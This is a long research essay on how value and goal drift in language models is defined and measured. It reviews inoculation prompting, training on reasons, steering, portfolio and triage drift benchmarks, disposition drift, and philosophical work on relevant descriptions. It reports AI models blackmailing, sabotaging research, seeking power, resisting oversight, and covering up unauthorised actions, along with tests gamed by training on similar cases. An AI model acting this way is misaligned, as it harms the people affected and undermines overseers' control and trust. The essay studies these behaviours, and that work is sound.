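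Kwon and colleagues compared two predictors of how strongly different test prompts cued misconduct. One was how closely a prompt's text resembled the inoculation prompt, as measured by a separate language model. The other was how closely the Qwen model's internal state, just before it replied, resembled its average state on the inoculated training examples. The internal state was the better predictor. Its rank correlation with misconduct was 0.89 for the 7B model and 0.77 for the larger 14B model, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the text. In a similar experiment on capital letters, the correlations for the internal state were higher, at 0.90 and 0.92, while the text did not predict the behavior.

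So the relevant cue is the model's representation of the prompt. The model could be putting "You write secure code" and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" into the same broad category, perhaps as remarks about whether the assistant can be trusted. Or both prompts could simply put the model into a state that training had linked to bad answers. The correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities, and Kwon and colleagues point out that the correlations also don't show that the internal state causes the misconduct.

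*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine misconduct more tightly by using an invented word for a quarantined environment. Misconduct often returned when the researchers negated the prompt or replaced the invented word with English synonyms, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. The researchers conclude that the boundary depends on the word more than on its meaning in context. The negation result supports this conclusion, because a model that understood "this is not a quarantined environment" should have behaved well. The synonym result is harder to reconcile with it, because the synonyms share the invented word's meaning but not its spelling. The model seems to have learned what the word was about without learning how negation changes the meaning of the prompt.

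Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on text it had produced itself, or including written reasoning in the training examples, reduced misconduct under prompts with cues but did not eliminate it. Inoculation also removed most of the misconduct under ordinary prompts, which is useful if the developer knows that some remains.

### Training on the reasons

Developers can put a description in the prompt that comes before an output, or in the output itself by training the model to explain what it is doing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took the bad option 22% of the time on average.

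The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining the bad option in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged the AI to think about honesty, rules and its own uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still declined in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

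In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, but the AI faced no dilemmas itself. This dataset matched the best result with 3 million tokens of text, while the larger set of dilemmas had needed about 85 million. The model trained on it also did better on a broad automated audit of its conduct. Training on cases like the test had improved test scores without making the model safer in the audit, which is bad because the test no longer reveals a problem that is still there.

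In Anscombe's terms, the examples with reasons answer the question "Why?" and the others mostly don't. It would be natural for a learner to generalize further from the examples with reasons. Someone who has seen an assistant decline a bribe could conclude that it avoids bribes, or this employer, or long emails. If the assistant says that it won't deceive people, that rules out most of those conclusions.

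But the experiment did not hold the outputs fixed. The examples shared a decision and differed in nearly everything else. As the last step in making the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice, or both. The reasons were also explanations written for the user, and the model's private reasoning was switched off in these datasets. So the result doesn't establish that the reasons a model learned to state are the reasons it acts on.

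A result in the study's appendix fits the idea of surprise better than the idea of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction telling the AI to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misalignment more than training on the same kind of responses without the instruction. That is consistent with the formula above, because the instruction makes good behavior less likely before training, so the model has more to learn. It makes little sense to say that the model learned good conduct under the description "ruthless".

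Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage cancer research in the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think safety training had taught the model to associate good behavior with the character called Claude, and that it relied on what it had learned about AIs from fiction when it played a different character. To change what models had learned about AIs, they trained them on documents about Claude's values and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

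The experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the two imagined copies of the health assistant. The researchers trained models on documents discussing a specification, a statement of how the model should behave and why, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. The specification's description of the behavior was not in the prompts that came with the examples, so it couldn't have worked as a cue the way "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did.

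This is the best evidence here that a description can shape what a model learns from an output. A simpler explanation to exclude first is that the model learned the values directly from the documents and the examples added nothing. In that case, a model trained on the documents alone would behave the same way.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He says efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

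The two accounts are compatible, because one training method can be much better than another and still fall short. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on reasons carried over further than training on bare refusals, on a limited set of tests and mostly with older models. Lindsey's remark is a broad judgment about how far training carries over. It doesn't include a rate, so it can't be compared with the 3%, but it is a good reason not to read that 3% as the rate at which Claude would misbehave in every setting.

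### Turning a value up and down

Researchers can also study values by altering a model's internal activity while it reads, without changing its training. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tried this on six open models with ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity. For each value, they trained a probe on abstract passages about it and on unrelated passages, and used the probe to identify a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that value. They could then push the activity along that direction, which they call steering, and ask the model questions.

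The same probes responded to stories about concrete events, even though they were trained only on abstract discussion. Steering a model toward equality also made it more likely to judge that a concrete event had to do with equality, and more likely to choose the action that favored equality. Steering it away had the opposite effect. But when the researchers asked whether an abstract passage was about equality, the average answer stayed near 50% regardless of steering.

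Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors, or that abstract passages may lie in a region where steering has hardly any visible effect. If the first suggestion is right, a model's conduct could shift while its understanding of the value stayed the same, which would matter to anyone studying value drift.

The experiment doesn't support that much. The researchers removed items on which the model already had a firm opinion from the concrete tests but kept them in the abstract test, where they made up nearly all the passages. Suppose a push adds 1 to the log-odds of a "relevant" answer. An event that starts at 50% moves to 73%, but a passage that starts at 99.9% moves only to 99.96%. We'd also expect an average near 50% from a mixture of clearly relevant and clearly irrelevant passages. So the push could have been equally strong in both tests but visible in only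 one. The researchers note that steering mainly moves intermediate cases. A fair comparison would use items the model is undecided about in both tests.

One reason to doubt that steering changed the models' values, even temporarily, is that values last, whereas the effect of steering ends when the researchers stop applying it. Similarly, a drug that makes someone reckless for an evening hasn't changed what the person cares about. But a developer could make the steering permanent, so how long it lasts isn't the most interesting problem.

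A harder problem is that steering changed how the models *described* events. A model that becomes more inclined to see a seating plan as a matter of equality may choose differently for that reason, even if it gives equality the same weight as before. As with the health assistant's update, a changed belief could look like a changed value. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could state in the prompt exactly how each option affects equality, check that steering no longer changes the model's judgment of those effects, and see whether it still changes the choice. If it does, the weight the model gives equality has probably changed.

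### Descriptions or only context?

The training experiments can be read in two ways. On the *description reading*, a model learns a behavior as a certain kind of behavior, done for a certain reason, and the words attached to it in training help determine the kind and the reason. On the *context reading*, those words, like any other text, change the model's predictions about what comes next, and training ties the behavior to situations that the model represents in a similar way.

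The failure of the irrelevant prompts is compatible with both readings, because the context reading also allows a prompt's meaning to matter. "Malicious" makes malicious text more likely because of what the word means. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The model had learned to associate the name with Spanish, but it is hard to see the name as a reason for speaking Spanish.

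The context reading explains more about inoculation. It accounts for why innocent and wicked framings both work, why a prompt that denies a behavior can bring it back, and why a mention of fish can have much the same effect as a description. The description reading has better support from *Model Spec Midtraining*, where no cue accompanied the examples, and some from *Teaching Claude Why*, where reasons carried over to unfamiliar tests. Neither paper shows that the model acts *for* the reasons it learned about.

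The two copies of the health assistant suggest a more direct test. Each copy learns from the same refusals, with a note about protecting users in one case and about protecting the company in the other. The experimenter then removes the notes and uses the guarantees from the earlier test of intention:

| Test prompt, without the notes | Description reading | Context reading |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist checks every user's medicines | The user-protecting copy answers and the company-protecting copy declines | The copies behave alike |
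| A new law protects the company from all claims | The user-protecting copy declines and the company-protecting copy answers | The copies behave alike |
| "Protecting users from danger" appears in the prompt, but a pharmacist has already removed the danger | The user-protecting copy answers | The user-protecting copy declines, because the words match its training |

The last row matters most because its prompt uses the language of danger but gives no reason to refuse, so the two readings predict opposite replies. The pharmacist prompt doesn't mention danger, so a copy that had only linked talk of danger to refusing could pass that test by accident.

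The experimenter should also train a pair of copies with meaningless labels, such as "blue mode" and "green mode", to measure how much two copies differ when the labels give no reason for the behavior. Both copies need some training examples in which the assistant answers harmless questions, or they may learn to decline everything. No guarantee would then change their replies, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the description mattered.

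## How do drift studies and judges choose a description?

An experimenter who trained two copies of the health assistant on different notes would still have to decide which of their replies count as different. Researchers who measure drift have to make the same decision, because they can't count departures from a goal or a value without first defining a departure. To define one, they use one true description of the behavior and leave out others. In several recent studies, another true description of the same outputs would have changed the verdict.

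### Buying, selling and holding

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had AI agents manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. They instructed each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the portfolio companies' carbon emissions, and each stock suited only one of those goals. They then used news stories and stakeholder emails to push the agent toward the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

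The study measured two kinds of drift. Drift through action is the drop in the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that is still in the wrong stocks when the agent has pursued another goal as a temporary step and then has to return to its own.

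Under pressure alone, with instructions that only stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 for drift through action when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other one, reduced drift significantly in every case.

When agents had to return to cutting emissions after a period of chasing profit, the two scores diverged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had almost no drift through action when there was no added pressure, but the longer it had spent chasing profit, the more of the old stocks it failed to sell.

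Suppose an agent starts this last phase with $100 million in polluting companies, receives another $50 million, and puts the new money into clean ones. If it sells nothing and prices stay the same, its drift through action is 0, and its drift through inaction is about 0.67 compared with a run that ends with no polluting stocks. "It invests in clean companies" and "It keeps the firm invested mostly in polluters" are both true.

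It is fair to count a failure to sell as a departure, because the second description is closer to the goal, which was about the companies in the portfolio, and because the researchers had told the agents to sell high-emission stocks in this phase. An even wider description would make the two scores matter less. Selling a polluter's shares to another investor does not in itself reduce emissions, so an agent that sells and an agent that holds might do equally little for the climate.

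Giving in to the pressure can also be described as persistence. Arike and colleagues noticed that their messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. They wrote one email, for example, to persuade the agent that it could help pension funds by pursuing profit. An agent that agreed would abandon the emissions goal, but it might be acting on a disposition to help people that its developer had trained into it. The goal came from a few sentences of instructions, so if a value has to be lasting, the disposition is the better candidate.

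At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini, which drifted the most, stated a goal at odds with its instructions in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers fit the drift scores but are not independent of them, because the agent could see its own earlier trades and might have named whatever goal they seemed to serve.

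Small scores can also overstate drift, because the researchers counted any movement toward the goal as zero before averaging. If chance alone moved half the runs 0.1 toward the goal and half 0.1 away from it, the average drift would be 0.05 rather than zero.

### Drift from another agent's record

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with a profit goal, and every newer model kept to that goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

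Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so that an agent could recover fully:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

If the agent has invested its whole budget, the drift score is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. If it holds some cash, each dollar of cash counts half as much as a dollar in the wrong stocks. An agent that held only cash would therefore score 0.5 without buying any of the wrong stocks.

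After the harder handover, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones that GPT-4o mini had bought. The researchers say they "interpret" this as drift, because the instructions explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. These are good reasons to call it a failure. But the score measures the state of the portfolio, which partly reflects GPT-4o mini's purchases. It is accurate to say that the newer model left the firm holding environmental stocks, but not that it bought them.

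The failure could also be a misreading of the instructions. When the researchers left out the explicit requirement that the budget include stocks the agent already held, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly, though it did so consistently with the requirement in place. At least some of this model's apparent drift came from an unclear instruction. The other models changed little, so this explanation doesn't work for them.

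The choice of description matters most in the study's second task, where the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions tell it to put insured patients first, while pressure to put the sickest first comes from patients' deaths and messages from the administration. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. The study measures drift as the number of pairs of patients whose order violates the instructions, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs.

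Suppose two insured patients have sprained wrists and an uninsured one is having a heart attack. If the agent puts the heart attack patient first, both pairs that the insurance rule covers are in the wrong order, and its drift is 1, the maximum. If it puts that patient last, its drift is 0. Most of the newer models had low drift in this task. The researchers set out to measure persistence, and low drift counts as persistence under the description "follows the operator's instructions". If the description is "puts patients' lives first", putting the heart attack patient last is evidence that the model lacks that value or gives it less weight than obedience.

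### Opinions, choices and the order of arguments

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, looked for changes during training in the values a model expresses. They defined a model's value on a topic, such as immigration, as the average probability that its answers support it, oppose it or stay neutral. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to successive versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, generated five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify the stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

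The first stage of training, in which a model imitates example answers, had a strong and early effect. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Instead training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

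A model that becomes more neutral may have lost an opinion or become more restrained. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse or stay neutral. A model trained on those answers may have learned "I have no view on immigration", "I shouldn't influence people's views" or just the usual wording of a refusal. Its stance would be neutral in each case. Two models might also both support immigration, one because it helps the economy and the other because it helps refugees. They would have the same value by the study's definition, but different values if a value is a disposition to treat something as a reason.

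The researchers report that the next stage of training, in which a model learns from preferred and rejected answers, usually changed values very little. Some of their figures seem too large for that description. On climate change, one method, SimPO, raised support by 0.27, more than the change in support for immigration that they attributed to Alpaca. The definition of a stance doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as drift.

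Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, measured each model's values in two ways without changing the model in between. First, they asked it to choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure with honesty, courage and compassion, among other values, and silence with privacy and independence. Using a rating method from multiplayer games, they scored each choice as a win for one team of values over the other. Second, they asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

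The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated for ten models from five families. Rankings from long answers with different numbers of arguments also often disagreed. So an assessor who used short answers before an update and long answers after it could find a large change in values even if the developer had changed nothing.

The models may still have had stable values. The dataset supplies the descriptions in the first test, so a model that tells Emma to disclose gets credit for honesty and courage even if it based its answer only on the law. Random variation also limits how closely two measures can agree. If one measure correlates with itself at 0.8 when repeated, and the other at 0.5, we'd expect the two to correlate with each other at no more than √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if both measured the same preferences. This probably explains part of the result for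 OLMo-7B, whose long answers agreed poorly even with one another.

### One model with reasoning on and off

In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University published *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which describes a method for measuring drift with known precision. Kaplan defines a disposition as a stable tendency to behave a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or passing up chances to gain influence. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests for self-interest. A model can seek resources or powers beyond what its task needs, decline them, or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned.

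Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across versions. Drift is the difference between how often a version gives aligned answers and how often the version trained only on correct advice does. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

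A preliminary test of seven dispositions shows how a broad description can miss a change. Training on entirely harmful advice lowered the overall rate of aligned answers by only 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points, and those about accepting human oversight fell by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If all seven dispositions had counted equally and the other five had stayed the same, these two falls would have lowered the overall rate by about 5 points, well within the interval. Someone who looked only at the overall rate could easily have reported no drift. Because effects chosen for their size tend to shrink when retested, Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dispositions, and aligned answers about self-interest fell by 12 points in the new test.

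The main experiment compared the same trained versions with reasoning switched on and off:

| Harmful share of the training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
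| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

When three-quarters of the training answers are harmful, the model seems badly changed if it answers without reasoning, but unchanged if it reasons first. In another experiment with the same version, letting the model reason only a little, for up to 256 tokens, reduced the drift from about 21 points to about 5. Filling that space with dots also seemed to reduce the drift, but by less, and that result is uncertain.

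Kaplan concludes that the drift was there all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers, which treats the direct answers as the model's real disposition. But "It declines extra power after thinking" also describes a stable tendency, and that tendency survived. One of Kaplan's own explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. If so, training changed one of two dispositions, and it is misleading to say that the other was hiding the change. We don't usually conclude that a person's considered choice hides the real values shown by their first impulse.

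Measurements of the model's internal activity give some support to Kaplan's reading. With 75% harmful answers, a signal associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its position in the fully harmful version. But Kaplan took these measurements with reasoning switched off, so we'd expect them to match the direct answers. The signal also responds to harmless changes. Training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model behave in a less aligned way.

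Kaplan also checked whether the model reached a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. It did this in under 2% of replies, so there is little sign of deliberate concealment. The practical danger is the same either way, because operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money.

### How people judge side effects

Human judges also choose descriptions, and whether the outcome is good or bad affects their choice. The best-known evidence is from Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a company chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the program, and the harm follows. In the second, the program helps the environment, and the chairman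 is just as indifferent.

When the program harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the program helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, with 42 people and a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers, the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in the two experiments gave an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

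Larger studies have found the same pattern. FORRT's online replication atlas lists two successful replications in its entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. In the first, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), the effect size was d = 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original study. The statistic d measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), 90.5% of a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany called the harm intentional, and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap varied with gender, migration background and whether people held managerial jobs.

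One Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), did not find the asymmetry. In it, 416 students each read one of 16 scenarios, with 26 students per scenario. These groups are small, but normally large enough to show a gap as wide as Knobe's. The different result may be due to the scenarios or the population, so we can't assume that people everywhere judge side effects asymmetrically.

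Philosophers disagree about whether the asymmetry is a mistake. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame affects what they call intentional. Others think people draw conclusions about the chairman's attitudes, which seems reasonable if the question is what he values. Someone who cared about the environment would have hesitated on hearing about the harm, so going ahead is evidence that he doesn't care. Going ahead with a program that helps the environment is no evidence that he cares, since the program makes money anyway.

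The same reasoning applies to a chatbot only if it can foresee the harm, as the chairman could because he had been told what would happen. A health assistant that gives dangerous advice because it has wrong information about a drug is more like Hamlet, who didn't know whom he was stabbing.

In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people online. Participants judged actions that cause harm as a by-product to be less wrong than actions that cause it directly, with effect sizes of about 0.46. So a judge could accept that a developer or a system harmed users intentionally and still be more lenient because the harm was a side effect.

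### Counting acts and reading changes

Outcomes also affect whether people treat an act and its consequence as one thing. In *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, Ulatowski (2008) gave 75 philosophy students a version of Anscombe's pump story. Smith operates the pump, hears that the water is poisoned, and says he only wants to earn his pay. 61% of the students said that operating the pump was the same thing as poisoning the household. In another version, the household is ill and the water contains an antibiotic. Only 13% said that operating the pump was the same thing as saving the household.

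Neither Anscombe's theory nor Goldman's gives different counts for poison and medicine, so the result suggests that ordinary judgments don't follow either one consistently. The result comes from a single small sample, and Ulatowski asked about the same "thing" rather than the same act, so students may have understood "thing" in different ways. Still, it fits Knobe's pattern, because people were much more willing to extend the description of Smith's act to include a death than a rescue.

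People also differ in whether they generally describe actions widely or narrowly. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied this in the 1980s under the name *action identification*. They argued that people prefer to think of their actions in terms of purposes and effects, and turn to the details when an action becomes difficult. Their questionnaire lists 25 everyday actions and asks people to choose a description of each. For locking a door, the narrow description is putting a key in the lock and the wide one is securing the house.

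Their theory is mainly about how people understand their own actions, so applying it to readers of chatbot transcripts is an inference. But if those readers have the same habit, one may describe a response as "declined a question" and another may describe the same response as "protected a user", and the disagreement would reflect a difference between the readers.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they consider good than in behavior they consider bad. Observers tend to say that a neglectful father who becomes caring was good deep down all along, but that a caring father who becomes neglectful has lost touch with who he really is. People's own moral values also affected which behavior they saw as coming from the true self.

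If people judge AI systems in the same way, they will often reach a verdict on the health assistant without any evidence about its reasons. If they hear that the update halved the number of users harmed, they may say that the assistant always cared about users and has found a better way to protect them, but if they hear that the harm nearly doubled, they may say that it has stopped caring. Yet the harm rate can change while the assistant's outputs stay the same, as with the drug website. Two people who disagree about whether chatbots should answer drug questions might also disagree about which version was the "real" assistant.

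### What AI graders count

Researchers now leave much of this judging to other AI models. These graders can apply the same definition thousands of times. When Kaplan's grader scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. This shows that the grader adds little random noise, but the definition could still be the wrong one.

Whether a study finds drift can depend on how it counts hedged answers. Suppose a model declines extra powers in 90 of 100 replies, hedges in 8 and seeks them in 2. After an update, it declines in 70, hedges in 28 and still seeks them in 2. Kaplan's rule doesn't count hedged answers as aligned, so the aligned rate falls by 20 points. If only seeking extra powers counted as a departure, the same replies would show no drift. The extra hedging might be an early sign of lost restraint, or the model might just have become wordier.

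The grader had to categorize every reply, even those that misunderstood the question and answered as if it were about the user. When Kaplan set these replies aside, the main findings stayed the same, but three marginal ones disappeared, including a 6-point drift in the Qwen model after training on risky financial advice.

Kaplan also had a second AI model grade the replies from 1 to 7 with a written rubric. The two graders agreed on the large effects but disagreed when Kaplan compared the version trained on correct advice with the original model, both without reasoning. The first grader found aligned self-interest answers 5 points more common in the trained version, while the second scored that version 0.14 lower on average. Both differences are small, and the first was among the three that disappeared. The graders were different models with different instructions, so the disagreement can't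 be attributed to wording alone.

Cutoffs have a similar effect to wording. The inoculation studies used cutoffs of 30 and 50 out of 100. If an update lowered many answers' alignment scores from 60 to 40, measured misalignment would rise sharply with the cutoff at 50 but not at all with the cutoff at 30.

Kaplan argues that a grader's biases matter less for measuring drift than for measuring safety, because they cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. They do cancel out when nothing has changed, but they can still make a real difference look too small. The grader of medical answers labeled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful, and it never mislabeled a correct one. When the measured share of harmful answers from one model rose from zero to 54%, the true share probably rose to about 70%.

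Biases can even reverse a verdict if an update changes the kind of harm. Suppose a grader notices 95% of blunt harmful advice but only 50% of subtle harmful advice. The old version gives blunt harmful advice in 20 of 100 replies, and the new one gives subtle harmful advice in 30 of 100. The grader will find about 19 harmful replies before the update and 15 after it, so the score will improve even though the number of harmful replies rose by half.

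A direct test of wording would keep the replies and the grader fixed and change only the definition. For the health assistant, the grader could check whether each reply "avoids giving risky advice" under one rubric and whether it "avoids leaving the user in danger" under another. It would not matter if both versions of the assistant scored 10 points higher under the second rubric, because the measured drift would be the same. But if scores fell from 90% to 20% under the first rubric and rose from 60% to 65% under the second, the two measures of drift would differ by 75 points, entirely because of the wording.

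## Is there a principled way to pick the relevant description?

When two rubrics lead to opposite verdicts on the same replies, a judge can get either verdict by choosing the rubric. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner accused Anscombe of doing much the same in her argument about contraception. To avoid this charge, a judge needs a way to choose descriptions before they know which verdict would suit them. Philosophers have proposed several ways, mostly while arguing about Kant's ethics or about killing civilians in war.

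### Anscombe's objection to Kant

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that people test an act by its *maxim*, the principle on which they would be acting. Under his universal law formula, an act is permissible only if the person could consistently will that everybody act on the same maxim. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money plans to borrow it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. His maxim fails the test because if everybody who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money by making one.

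But a maxim includes a description of the act, and the man could choose a different one. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) called Kant's test useless unless he stipulated what counts as a relevant description. She thought Kant had missed this because his convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him that a lie could have any other relevant description.

Suppose the man describes his plan as "making a false promise on a wet Tuesday to a left-handed lender who keeps a parrot". If everybody in that position lied, a few lenders might lose money, but people would go on trusting promises, so this maxim passes. Some philosophers would exclude proper names from moral descriptions. That doesn't help much, because general terms can also pick out a single person, as Timmons recognizes in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*.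 Extra detail can also make a harmless act fail. For example, if everybody went to a beach at dawn to be alone, nobody could be alone there.

In *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, Vaccarino Bremner (2022) applies Kant's test to the man at the pump. She finds that "I am moving my arm" passes, while a maxim of fatally poisoning the people in the house leads to a contradiction. She also discusses a sequence from Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that general principles can capture morality. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offense. If the court convicted the person unjustly, it is wrong again. All three descriptions can be true of one act, and the verdict changes with each new detail.

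Picking the fullest description doesn't settle which one is relevant, because no description is complete. Somebody has to decide when to stop adding details, and they might stop when they like the verdict.

Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who thought that an act falling under a single principle based on utility should be judged by that principle. She objected that almost any act can be described so that it falls under several. A utilitarian could respond by dropping the principles and judging each act by its effect on total happiness. As Timmons notes, David Lyons pointed out in 1965 that an act's utility in this simple sense doesn't depend on how we describe the act. But we still have to compare the act with its alternatives, and a doctor who lists only "operate" and "don't operate" may reach a different conclusion from one who also lists "operate next week".

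### The agent's own principle

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who studied under Anscombe at Oxford, defended Kant's test in *Acting on Principle* (1975). In the second edition (2013), she argues that any theory that sets a condition on principles and claims to guide action faces the problem of relevant descriptions. She had already met a similar difficulty in rational choice theory, which assumes that one can list all of an agent's options, and this was one reason she lost her early enthusiasm for the theory.

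Her solution is to test the principle on which the agent actually acts or proposes to act. The borrower wants money and would tell the same lie to a lender without a parrot, so the parrot is not part of his maxim. We can check whether a detail belongs in a maxim by changing it and asking whether the agent would still have his reason, much as we checked whether the pumper was trying to poison anyone.

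The disadvantage is that people can be ignorant, biased or self-deceived, and their maxims may then leave out something important. O'Neill accepted this. In a passage Timmons quotes, she wrote that Kant's theory "tells us how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". Someone judging an act from outside often wants to know whether it was right.

Vaccarino Bremner mentions Hannah Arendt's extreme example of Adolf Eichmann, who believed he was acting on Kantian principles even while organizing Nazi death camps. That belief doesn't mean his real maxim would have passed Kant's test. But an official who had trained himself to think only about punctual trains might sincerely act on a maxim about nothing else, and on O'Neill's solution, we should test that maxim.

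O'Neill advises people to guard against ignorance and bias when they form their maxims. Timmons objects that this advice depends on knowing what is relevant. A person about to act usually doesn't need to know what is happening in their nerves, but may need to know whether someone is standing in the way. To explain why one kind of ignorance matters and the other doesn't, O'Neill would need the account of relevance that her solution was supposed to replace.

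In later work, O'Neill treated maxims as fundamental intentions, described in fairly general terms, that guide more specific ones. Timmons finds it unclear how general they should be. More recently, O'Neill has argued that practical judgment is about what to do, so there is no act yet to describe. We have to notice bullying before we can consider what to do about it, but noticing it doesn't settle whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that the description already guides the decision, since someone who sees "bullying" has a reason to step in, while someone who sees "teasing" may laugh it off.

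### What people learn to notice

Barbara Herman, another defender of Kant, thinks that people learn which features matter through "rules of moral salience", which they acquire as part of their moral upbringing. *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) quotes her as saying that these rules provide "descriptive moral categories" for forming maxims that Kant's procedure can then assess. For instance, someone brought up to notice deception will recognize that a proposed sales pitch is deceptive before deciding whether to use it. The rules stop the person from testing the plan simply as "talking to a customer", though they don't themselves forbid anything.

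This makes the choice of description less arbitrary for any one person, but upbringings differ. A person raised among slaveholders may have learned to notice the theft of a slave and to overlook what slavery does to the slave. Herman tries to base the rules more firmly on our awareness of ourselves as moral agents, which she traces to Kant's account of the moral law. Vaccarino Bremner argues that the passage Herman relies on is about the universal law formula itself, so it can't be an independent source of relevant descriptions.

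Tsu defends the particularist view that such rules play no essential role in moral perception. Vaccarino Bremner takes a middle position, in which people form principles from particular cases and revise them when a new case reveals something they had missed. That seems a sensible account of how people learn, but it is less useful for constraining a judge, who may revise the principle in response to the very case being judged.

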